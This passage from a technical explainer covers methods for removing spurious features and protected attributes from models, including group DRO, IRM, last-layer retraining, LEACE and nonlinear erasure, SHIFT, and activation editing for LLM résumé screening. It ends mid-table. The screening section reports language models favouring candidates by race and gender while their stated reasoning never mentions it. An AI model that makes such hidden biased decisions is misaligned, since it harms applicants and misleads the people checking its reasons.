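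Group DRO depends on correct labels. When Jo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels at random, its worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9%, and with 30% flipped it fell to 52.2%. Mislabelled images have high losses, and the algorithm responds to high losses whatever their cause. With 30% of labels flipped, the similarity-based weights still gave a worst-group accuracy of 85.3%, because a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird does not resemble the waterbirds in the reference set. However, the reference set itself needs correct labels.

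### Invariant risk minimisation

Group DRO requires someone to record the background of every training image. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues' method from the first section, needs no such labels, only training sets, called environments, that differ in the strength of the spurious correlation. The practical version of the objective is

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ × (dRₑ(w × f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

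where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, w is a number that scales the model's score up or down, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero when no rescaling would improve the model in that environment. The penalty therefore favours scores that are already at their best scale in every environment at once.

Colored MNIST, the red and green digits from the first section, shows why this should work. The shape of a digit predicts the label equally well in both training sets, so its ideal score is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in each. The ideal score for colour is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in one set and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the other. No single score for colour is ideal in both sets, so a model that relies on colour incurs a penalty that a model relying on shape avoids.

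The penalty is small, though. With a compromise score of 1.73 for colour, the penalties over the two sets add up to only 0.015, while the losses add up to 0.28 less than those of the shape model. λ has to exceed about 19 before the shape model does better even in this simple comparison. *Fishr* (2021) reports that the original result used a λ of about 91,000, applied after a warm-up of 190 steps. These settings came from a random search over 50 trials.

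IRM did well on the problem it was built for, coming within about six points of the greyscale network's 73% on the recoloured test digits. A later variant, meta-IRM, reached 70.4%, according to a table in *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025).

Group DRO fails or succeeds on the same digits depending on how the developer forms the groups. *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) reports that IRM and related penalties learned the shape of the digit while group DRO did not. Jo and colleagues, who grouped images by label and colour, report 73.1% for group DRO. The results probably differ because the earlier experiment used the two training sets as groups. Colour predicts the label in both sets, so a model can rely on colour and still have a low worst-group loss.

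Critics of IRM showed how much its success depended on the design of the digits problem. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved that for linear models the method generally needs more environments than there are spurious features. Each environment imposes one condition on the model, and each spurious feature adds a weight that can be adjusted to meet those conditions, so with too few environments some combination of spurious features meets them all. For nonlinear models, they proved that a predictor can nearly satisfy the penalty on the training environments but, on sufficiently different data, behave like one trained without the penalty. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found failures on Colored MNIST itself, most clearly in variants where colour, rather than the digit, had the stable link to the label.

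Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) then compared methods under equal conditions on seven image datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. No method, including IRM, beat carefully tuned plain training by more than about one point on average. In most of those datasets, the environments differ in style, such as photographs and sketches, rather than in the strength of one shortcut. The comparison shows that the conditions that favour IRM are uncommon in practice, but it does not contradict the result on the digits. Waterbirds comes as a single training set, and the recent comparisons on it do not include IRM.

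### Retraining the last layer

In an image classifier of this kind, a feature extractor φ turns an image x into a list of numbers z = φ(x), and a last layer turns these numbers into a score for each class, Wz + b. In 2022, many researchers thought plain training left the extractor short of useful features whenever an easier shortcut was available. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by showing trained networks the test birds on a plain grey background.

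| Training data | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% of images | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% of images | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks that did badly on unusual backgrounds recognised the birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data, but they gave too much weight to the background in the final score. The score for a composite image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much like the log-odds classifier in the first section. The last row of the table shows a weakness of deleting the unwanted feature from the data. A network trained here without landscapes still misclassified a quarter of its worst group when landscapes appeared.

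Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy, deep feature reweighting or DFR, follows from the diagnosis:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze the extractor φ.
3. Take held-out images with known groups and draw the same number from each group, to form a balanced set B.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one on B by logistic regression:

minimise over W and b: (1/|B|) Σ ℓ(Wφ(xᵢ) + b, yᵢ) + λ × (size of W)

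Retraining the last layer combines a data intervention with an internal edit, because balanced data determine the new weights but only that layer changes. It takes minutes on one graphics processor. Held-out images matter because the network has already fitted its training images. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the training images worked considerably less well.

DFR can succeed where correcting the threshold cannot. In Woodworth and colleagues' examples from the previous section, that correction failed because the model's output no longer contained the information from the permitted feature. DFR uses the layer before the output, which can still contain that information.

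Whether the earlier layers hold the information depends on the network and the features. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label perfectly, the networks scored 0% on their worst group. With a new last layer, they still classified the harder picture with high accuracy if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. On Waterbirds, much of the information about birds probably comes from earlier training on general photographs. When Chew and Wang started from a network without that training, DFR reached only 73.3% on the minority groups, compared with 67.4% for plain training and 76.7% for group DRO.

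DFR also leaves some of the dependency in place. Chew and Wang measured it on images that join a digit to a photograph of an object. They swapped the digit for one from another image, recorded how far the network's output moved, did the same with the object, and calculated the object's share of the total movement. The share was 69.9% after plain training and 81.6% after DFR, compared with 95.6% for a network trained on data in which the digit predicted nothing. The network averages over all positions before the last layer, so many of the numbers in z respond to both the digit and the object, and the new last layer has to keep or drop each number whole. Replacing the average with a learned weighting of positions raised the share to 95.2%, but improved accuracy on the minority groups in Waterbirds by only about one point.

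### How the methods compare

In recent tables, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is about 88% for reweighting, 91% for group DRO and 92% or 93% for DFR. Two of the four comparisons below come from Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), who tested generated backgrounds in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, and Roder and Schweighofer (2026), who tested swapped backgrounds in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*.

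| Comparison | Plain training | Reweighting | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | 74.9% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Yadav and colleagues | 70.8% | – | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| Jo and colleagues | 62.6% | – | 90.6% | 90.2% (fitted on training images) |
| Roder and Schweighofer | 74.9% | – | 82.2% | 90.7% |

The set-ups match only partly. Group DRO and reweighting use the group of every training image, whereas DFR uses groups only in the validation set, the held-out images that developers normally reserve for choosing settings. But DFR also fits its last layer on those images, which the other two methods never train on. When DFR uses training images instead, as in Jo and colleagues' table, its lead over group DRO disappears. The lead is small anyway compared with the variation in group DRO's results, which differ by more than a point from run to run.

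How researchers choose the final model matters more. Most keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Roder and Schweighofer kept the version with the best ordinary accuracy, because a developer may not know the groups. Their figures are lower than other researchers' by about nine points for group DRO but only about two for DFR. Part of group DRO's apparent strength therefore seems to come from using group labels to decide when to stop training.

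The results support both methods over reweighting, and all three over plain training. They also suggest that group labels are less necessary than the early work implied. In Qiao and colleagues' table, SELF reached 93.0% on Waterbirds without group labels. It retrains the last layer on a roughly balanced set built from images on which the model and an auxiliary model disagree. On CelebA it reached 83.9%, compared with 88.3% for DFR.

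### When no photograph breaks the correlation

Removing the 240 images in the two minority groups leaves 4,555 images, all with a background that matches the bird. The balancing weights are then undefined, because two groups are empty. Group DRO can only minimise the worst loss of the two remaining groups, and DFR has no balanced set to fit. Roder and Schweighofer ran this experiment and tested the models on all four groups.

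| Method | Worst group with minority images | Worst group without them |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |

Every remedy in the table now does worse than no remedy. Yet Kirichenko and colleagues' network recognised 94% of birds on grey backgrounds after training on perfectly correlated data, so a network can still learn to recognise birds from such data. But the data do not indicate which feature the developer wants, because "waterbird" and "on water" are true of exactly the same images and a classifier based on either fits them perfectly. The developer has to supply that information from outside the data, and the methods of 2025 and 2026 differ in the form it takes.

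Surner and colleagues supply corrective pairs, each showing one bird on a land background and on a water background. Let R be the table of contributions that each feature makes to each class score. The method adds a loss equal to the average distance between the two tables in a pair,

L = (1/m) Σ ‖Rᵢ − Rᵢ′‖

where m is the number of pairs in the batch. A further term keeps the tables of different classes apart, so that the network cannot satisfy the loss by treating all images alike. Each training step first updates the network to reduce this corrective loss and then updates it on the ordinary task. If the network still classifies too many pairs inconsistently, the method shrinks the task update to a fraction of the corrective one. With 124 pairs, equal to 2.6% of the training data, worst-group accuracy rose from 37.9% to 86.3%. Forty pairs gave 83.9%, and 1,208 gave 87.0%.

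The same paper tests whether the pairs carry the missing information by reversing the task, so that the network has to classify the background and ignore the bird. Pairs that held the background fixed and changed the bird raised worst-group accuracy from 62.7% to 86.7%. Pairs can therefore push a network towards either feature, even when the two are perfectly correlated in the original images.

Roder and Schweighofer rebuilt the missing groups by swapping backgrounds. They marked which patches of 287 training images contained a bird and trained a small detector on them. The detector then separated bird from background in every image, a second network filled the hole that each bird left, and they trained the classifier on birds pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy reached 92.2%, compared with 79.1% in the same test for a 2021 method that requires an exact outline of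 every bird. The quality of the filling mattered little, as painting the hole in the image's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two points. Marking too little of the bird lowered accuracy severely, perhaps because pieces of it then remained in the background.

Images with generated backgrounds may help more as matched pairs than as extra training images. Yadav and colleagues kept the minority groups and used an image generator to place each bird in four new settings. They trained the network to give matching representations to the same bird in different settings, then applied group DRO, and reached 92.5%. Without the matching stage, the result was 89.6%.

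Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, work with background directions inside the network. They use CLIP and SigLIP 2, two models trained to match images with captions. In these models, the activation vector for a composite image lies close to the sum of a vector for the object and a vector for the background. The cosine similarity between the composite and the sum was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, where 1 means the same direction. The method uses this structure in two stages:

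1. Paste one object onto many random backgrounds and average the resulting vectors. The object's part stays the same, while the background parts converge on an average that is the same for every object and so says nothing about its class.
2. Train the network to produce this averaged vector whenever the object appears, whatever is behind it.

A simple classifier on top of the altered network, trained only on perfectly correlated images, reached 91.8% on the worst group with CLIP and 92.7% with SigLIP 2, compared with 24.5% and 21.9% on the unaltered networks. Control networks trained on the same composites with ordinary class labels reached 71.4% and 76.8%, so exposure to more varied images explains only part of the gain. Researchers have also ablated concept directions under a perfect correlation in text, as described in the case of models trained on insecure code.

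These results cannot be used to rank the three approaches, because the networks differ and so does the information that each approach receives. The scores may also be inflated, because the Waterbirds test images are composites and all three approaches train on composites. Zaazou and Thomas therefore tested their method on natural photographs of birds in usual and unusual surroundings. Worst-group accuracy was more than 10 points higher than with the unaltered networks on both pairs of species they tried. In photographs of vehicles, worst-group accuracy in telling cars from trucks rose by 30 points, although the pasted objects had included no trucks. However, the altered network becomes worse at recognising backgrounds.

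A large general model also has this problem. Roder and Schweighofer tested Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, on the Waterbirds test images without training it on the dataset. Its accuracy on the worst group was 70.6% with a prompt to ignore the background, and much lower without that instruction.

Each of these methods must change the unwanted feature without changing the wanted one. A developer can cut a bird out of a photograph along its outline, but gender in a portrait has no outline, and Zaazou and Thomas say that their method would not work on CelebA for this reason. Surner and colleagues tested their image pairs on CelebA, using an image editor to change each person's apparent gender while keeping the hair colour. The edits also altered other details. Worst-group accuracy rose to 74.7%, compared with 47.8% for plain training and 88.9% for group DRO, which uses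 labelled groups.

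## Occupations predicted from biographies: removing gender from text, training and representations

Gender is easier to remove from English text than from a portrait, because a program can delete the few words that mark it directly. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of deleting these words. They collected 397,340 online biographies that open with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They took the occupation from that sentence and the gender from the pronouns, then trained classifiers to choose among 28 occupations using the rest of the text. A recruiter might use such a classifier to search the web for candidates.

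The study compared a bag-of-words classifier, which records only which words occur, with one that averages word vectors and with a recurrent neural network that reads the words in order. For each occupation y, the researchers measured the gap

P(Ŷ = y | woman, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y | man, Y = y)

which equalized odds would require to be zero. The bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those it identified correctly, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a list even more male than the profession. The same pattern held across occupations: the fewer women in an occupation, the worse the classifiers did on those women. The correlation between the gap and the share of women was between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the classifier.

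Some of this came directly from gendered words. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped words such as "he" and "she", the bag-of-words classifier changed its predicted occupation for 5.5% of people, the classifier using averaged word vectors for 12.2% and the recurrent network for 4.6%.

### Deleting gendered words

The researchers then deleted each person's first name and eleven words, including "she", "his" and "Mr", and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps narrowed, but they remained very large for some occupations. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

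The edited biographies still revealed gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict gender from them, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations so that occupation gave no clue. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The network relied most on the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female".

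The occupation classifier used these words as proxies. The recurrent network assigns each word a weight that determines how much it contributes to the prediction. After names and pronouns were removed, the weight on "women" rose for every occupation, just as the proxy's weight rose in the worked example after retraining without z.

Deleting the proxies too would be impractical, because many words correlate with gender to some degree. It would also remove information about people's work. Men and women may specialise in different things within an occupation, and "women" in a doctor's biography may describe the patients. In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues instead changed the training objective to penalise correlation between the classifier's confidence in a person's true occupation and the word vector of the person's name. This method requires no gender labels.

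### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training is an objective intervention on the network's internal representation. An encoder h turns a text x into a list of numbers, and a classifier c predicts the label y from them. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the protected attribute z from the same numbers. The two sides have opposing objectives:

adversary: minimise ℓ(adv(h(x)), z)

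encoder and classifier: minimise ℓ(c(h(x)), y) − λ × ℓ(adv(h(x)), z)

In practice, both updates happen in one pass. The adversary's weights are updated to predict z better, and a gradient-reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder is updated to make those predictions worse. If the adversary ends up predicting z no better than chance, z appears to be gone from the representation.

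Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training removes a demographic attribute from a model's representations. They used tweets instead of biographies and trained models to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentions another user. The data were balanced, so guessing the attribute gives 50% accuracy. After adversarial training on sentiment, the adversary predicted the tweeter's race, which the dataset infers largely from dialect, with 49.0% accuracy. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

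| Task and attribute | Attribute accuracy of a fresh classifier, ordinary training | The same, adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

For gender, the method removed less than two of the ten points of leakage above chance and lowered accuracy on the task by about two points. Information probably remains recoverable because the encoder only has to defeat the current adversary, which must keep adapting as the encoder changes. A classifier trained after the encoder is fixed can learn whatever is left. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once. Each reduced the leakage further, but none eliminated it.

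### Nullspace projection and LEACE

Concept erasure can skip the contest by editing the representations of a finished model. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the procedure behind the BERT experiments in the first section:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the representation x. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Replace x with x − w(wᵀx)/‖w‖², which removes everything the classifier could read along w.
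3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat until it does no better than guessing.

In a small example, four people are each represented by two numbers. The men are at (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the women are at (2, 0) and (4, 2). The first number minus the second is 0 for both men and 2 for both women, so the linear classifier with the widest margin has w = (1, −1) and classifies all four correctly.

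| Person | Original | After one projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second man | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |
| First woman | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Second woman | (4, 2) | (3, 3) | (3, 2) |

One projection puts all four people on a diagonal line, with the men at 0 and 2 and the women at 1 and 3. A cut-off between 0 and 1 still classifies the gender of three of them correctly. A second projection removes the diagonal too and puts all four at the same point, which leaves no information for any task. BERT's representations have 768 dimensions, so each round removes a much smaller share of the dimensions, but every discarded direction may also carry information about occupations.

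LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs a single step. It relies on an exact condition, which He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, set out as follows. No linear predictor of gender can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if the two groups have the same average representation:

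E[x′ | woman] = E[x′ | man]

One direction of the proof assumes that the two groups have the same average representation. Any linear score then has the same average in both groups. With a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. Replacing every score with the shared average therefore never increases the loss, so no linear score does better than the best constant guess.

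Many edits equalise the averages. LEACE picks the one that moves the representations least, measured by average squared distance. For two groups its formula reduces to

x′ = x − δ × aᵀ(x − μ) / (aᵀδ), with a = Σ⁻¹δ

where μ is the overall average, δ is the difference between the group averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations. In the example, the men average (1, 1) and the women (3, 1), so δ = (2, 0) and μ = (2, 1). The covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which makes a proportional to (1, −1). The formula then gives

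x′ = (x₂ + 1, x₂)

Both groups now average (2, 1), and the second number, which never differed between them, is unchanged. Each person has moved a distance of 1. Setting the first number to 2 for everyone would also have equalised the averages, but the average squared movement would have been 2. LEACE moves people less because it uses the correlation between the two numbers.

The guarantee is exact only for the data used to calculate the averages and covariances. For new people, the group averages will differ a little. Researchers have also edited directions of this kind in large language models, including models that screen job applicants.

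### What linear erasure leaves behind

In that example, the representations of men and women coincide after erasure, so no classifier can distinguish them. Usually the representations still differ. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of nurses and professors, and 80% of the nurses and 20% of the professors are women. Let the representation be (t, g), where t is +1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and g is +1 for women and −1 for men. The covariance of t and g is 0.6, and LEACE turns (t, g) into (t − 0.6g, 0).

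| Group | Share of people | Before | First number after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 40% | (1, 1) | 0.4 |
| Male nurses | 10% | (1, −1) | 1.6 |
| Female professors | 10% | (−1, 1) | −1.6 |
| Male professors | 40% | (−1, −1) | −0.4 |

Women average 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0, and so do men, so a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss will give everyone the same answer. But a nonlinear classifier with cut-offs at −1, 0 and 1 recovers every person's gender, because women are below −1 or between 0 and 1 and men are everywhere else. Even a single cut-off at 0 is right for 80% of people, which is possible because the guarantee is about the loss, not accuracy. Training with the logistic loss does not find this cut-off because the people it misclassifies lie four times as far from it as the others.

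The table also shows that a linear reader can still recover gender when the person's occupation is known. Among nurses, the women are at 0.4 and the men at 1.6. Among professors, the women are at −1.6 and the men at −0.4. A single cut-off within each occupation therefore separates women from men. He and colleagues call this conditional leakage and prove that linear erasure cannot avoid it when the task and the attribute are associated.

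In the example of nurses and professors, suppose an eraser gave men and women the same average representation within each occupation, m₁ for nurses and m₀ for professors. Women overall would then average 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀ and men 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀. These are equal only if m₁ = m₀, in which case a linear classifier can no longer tell the occupations apart. A developer can therefore have at most two of the following: no linear trace of gender overall, no linear trace of gender within an occupation, and a linear signal for the occupation itself.

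He and colleagues tested the result on images by applying LEACE to the representations of four vision models. They used 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the one to erase. In all four models, the erased attribute could still be predicted among images with the same task label, and the difference between the overall test and the within-label test grew with the strength of the association between the two attributes. They also tried to hide the presence of a chest tube in chest radiographs, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung. A classifier trained on the erased representations did worse at finding chest tubes than a guess from the diagnosis alone, which would normally count as success, but chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

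Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each task label and lets the attribute remain predictable through its correlation with the task. On the radiographs, it recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost to LEACE, with a similar amount of conditional leakage on new patients. Equalising within each label is arguably more relevant for occupations, because the gap for surgeons compares men and women who are all surgeons. An eraser that removes gender only on average over all occupations can leave differences between male and female surgeons that produce this gap.

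### Nonlinear erasure

To prevent any classifier from recovering gender, an erasure method must make the representation statistically independent of gender, so the representations of men's and women's biographies must have the same distribution, not only the same average. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection that makes the distributions match. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep. Because approximate matching does not ensure equal averages, the developer can apply LEACE first to equalize them.

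Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, minimise a measure of dependence called HSIC. For n people it is estimated as

(1/n²) × trace(K H L H)

where K holds the similarity between every pair of representations, L holds the similarity between every pair of gender labels, and H subtracts averages. The value is high if people with similar representations tend to share a gender. With a suitable measure of similarity, and with unlimited data, it is zero only when the representation and gender are independent.

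Obliviator alternates between two steps. It trains a small network to lower the HSIC with gender while keeping it high with the original representation and, if labels are available, with occupation. It then selects combinations of the network's outputs that align with the information to keep and have no covariance with gender, and passes them to the next round. Removing the last traces takes the longest. On BERT's representations of the biographies, gender accuracy fell from 99.4% to 70% in 22 seconds, but going from 60% to chance took 324 seconds. (The high starting figure presumably reflects pronouns left in the text.)

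Akbari and colleagues measured how much gender information remained by training ten classifiers on each erased representation and reporting the best score. Results depended heavily on the classifier. In one test of a simpler eraser, neural networks predicted gender no better than chance, while a support vector machine, which can draw very irregular boundaries, reached about 80% accuracy. When judged by the best of the ten classifiers, the best earlier method left gender accuracy 8 points above chance on standard BERT and 14 points above it on BERT fine-tuned to predict occupations. Obliviator brought accuracy close to chance, which is 53.7%, the share of biographies that describe men.

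The paper does not prove that training makes the representation independent of gender, and one of its measurements suggests some dependence remained. If the representation were independent of gender, a classifier using it would predict each occupation equally often for men and women. The average difference in these rates fell only from 0.020 to 0.015 with BERT. The typical gap in true positive rates fell much more, from 0.157 to 0.046.

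Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder e compresses the representation x and a decoder d rebuilds it. The decoder also receives the person's gender c:

minimise (1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − d(e(xᵢ), cᵢ)‖² + λ × HSIC(e(x), c)

The decoder receives gender separately, so the encoder doesn't need to store it, but the encoder must store everything else required to rebuild x. Simai and colleagues prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the encoding is independent of gender, then no reader can recover gender from the encoding and no other gender-independent encoding retains more information about x. The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach this ideal. It also assumes that everything in x other than gender is independent of gender.

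Occupation violates that assumption, so complete erasure limits accuracy to 70% in the example of nurses and professors. After complete erasure, a classifier has to label the same share of women and men as nurses. Suppose it labels half of each group as nurses. Of 100 women, 80 are nurses and 20 are professors, so it gets at most 50 nurses and all 20 professors right. The same calculation for men also gives 70, and no other share does better. The LEACE version still separates the occupations perfectly, with nurses above zero and professors below.

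Tests on tweets show the same effect. When race and sentiment were unrelated in the data, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of predicting race to 55% while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, the same degree of erasure reduced sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%.

The method still affects how much accuracy a developer loses beyond this minimum. Simai and colleagues compared their autoencoder with Obliviator on the biographies, using representations from four language models. The range for Obliviator covers versions with and without occupation labels, which the autoencoder never uses.

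| Language model | Approximate gender accuracy after erasure | Occupation accuracy, autoencoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder's advantage is large, but the main comparison measures leakage only with neural networks, which missed much of the leakage in Akbari and colleagues' test. It also reports the best of five training runs for each method. Results also differ between language models. Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduced accuracy only slightly with DeepSeek when it could use occupation labels, and concluded that the loss mostly reflects how a model mixes gender with occupation. This can only be part of the explanation, because the occupations themselves differ in their share of women.

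### Switching off features by hand: SHIFT

All of these erasers use gender labels to decide what to remove, so they fail if gender and occupation match perfectly. If every nurse in the example were a woman and every professor a man, t and g would be the same number, and LEACE would delete both. The developer would have to use information from outside the data to distinguish gender from occupation, as with the bird photographs whose backgrounds always matched the birds.

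SHIFT, a method that Marks, Rager and colleagues presented in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), gets the distinction from a person's judgement. They trained a classifier on a small language model's activations using only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label as well as occupation did. The remedy had four steps:

1. Rewrite the language model's activations as sparse-autoencoder features.
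2. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's decisions, and keep the most influential ones.
3. Have a person look at the texts that activate each of these features and mark those that concern gender and not the job.
4. Set the marked features to zero and, optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still switched off.

On biographies of men and women in both occupations, the original classifier mostly predicted gender. With the marked features switched off, it mostly predicted occupation. After retraining, it named occupations about as accurately as a classifier trained on balanced data, and its answers matched gender about as often as expected by chance. Switching off individual neurons worked much less well, even though the researchers used balanced data to choose them. The same approach can also be used during fine-tuning, by ablating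 unwanted concepts as the model trains.

The comparison with neurons suggests that sparse autoencoders find better units to edit, but later work raises doubts about why. Shi and colleagues review a 2026 result in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from random starting values performed nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Repeating SHIFT with such an autoencoder would show how much of its advantage comes from features the language model actually uses. Shi and colleagues also point out that an autoencoder can split one of the network's features into several. A person who switches off the recognisable parts may leave others active, and the developer has no direct way to notice without biographies that break the correlation.

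## Language models screening job applicants: instructions or internal edits

Employers who screen applicants with a general-purpose language model usually don't train it. They write a prompt, add a résumé and ask whether to interview the candidate. They have no training set to rebalance, but they can tell the model to ignore race and gender or, if they have access to the weights, edit its activations. The choice may soon matter in court. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most large US companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

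### Instructions that stop working

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested both instructions and internal edits. They took 111 real résumés from IT workers and varied only the signs of race and gender, such as the name. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement on equal opportunity.

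In a simple test, the instructions seemed to work. Averaged over the four instructions, the gap between interview rates for Black and White applicants was below 2 percentage points in four open models and three commercial ones (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash). GPT-4o still favoured women by almost 4 points.

Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real prompt might contain: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the commercial models selected Black candidates for interviews more often than White ones by 7 to 9 points, and the gap was almost 12 points for Mistral Small 24B, an open model. With individual instructions, some gaps were about 15 points. Deleting every phrase about diversity from Meta's text left gaps of similar size, so those phrases were not the cause.

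Asking commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the race gap to between 0 and 4 points. Adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back up to between 5 and 8 points. All the substantial gaps favoured Black and female candidates.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' stated reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent identity, and again found no mention. In one case, the model accepted a military technician named Tamika Williams and described the government experience as transferable. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker and listed the government experience among its reasons, so a recruiter who saw only one of the answers would have no reason to suspect bias.

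### Affine concept editing

The internal remedy, affine concept editing, moves each activation to a neutral point between two groups. Karvonen and Marks calculated that point separately for race and gender in every layer:

1. Run the model on texts that describe people from the two groups, and average the activations h for each group:

r₊ = E[h | first group], r₋ = E[h | second group]

2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each component by its standard deviation σ, and rescale the result to length 1. (The small constant prevents division by zero.)

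d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001), u = d / ‖d‖

3. Find the midpoint between the two averages along this direction:

b = ½ (r₊ᵀu + r₋ᵀu)

4. While the model reads a résumé, shift every activation v so that its projection on u equals b:

v′ = v − (vᵀu − b)u

The last step subtracts one such term for race and another for gender in every layer and at every token (a word or piece of a word the model processes as a unit). Unlike group-specific cut-offs, this step can be applied without knowing the applicant's race or gender.

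Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (10, 6) for one group and (4, 2) for the other, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The difference between the averages is (6, 4). Dividing by the standard deviations gives (3, 4), and scaling that to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages project onto u at 10.8 and 4.0, so the midpoint is 7.4. An applicant with activations (10, 5) projects to 10, so the edit moves the activations back 2.6 along u to the midpoint, giving (8.44, 2.92).

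A simpler edit subtracts the whole projection, setting it to zero. Here it would move the same activation by 10, to (4, −3), far from where either group normally lies. Zero is the origin of the coordinates and need not be neutral between the groups. In early trials, Gemma-2 27B and Mistral still worked after this edit, but the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that the unusually large activations in Gemma-3 may be responsible. If typical projections are far from zero, the edit moves every activation by a large amount in each layer.

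Unlike LEACE, affine concept editing does not guarantee that the group averages become equal. In the example, the edited averages are (7.96, 3.28) and (6.04, 4.72). The distance between them falls from 7.2 to 2.4 but not to zero, because dividing by the standard deviations tilted u away from the line that joins the averages. A probe might therefore still detect race. Karvonen and Marks accept this because they aim to neutralise the concept's effect on decisions rather than remove every trace of it.

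### What the edit changed

The table gives the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Simple test | With Meta's description | The same, edited | Race signalled by college | The same, edited | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
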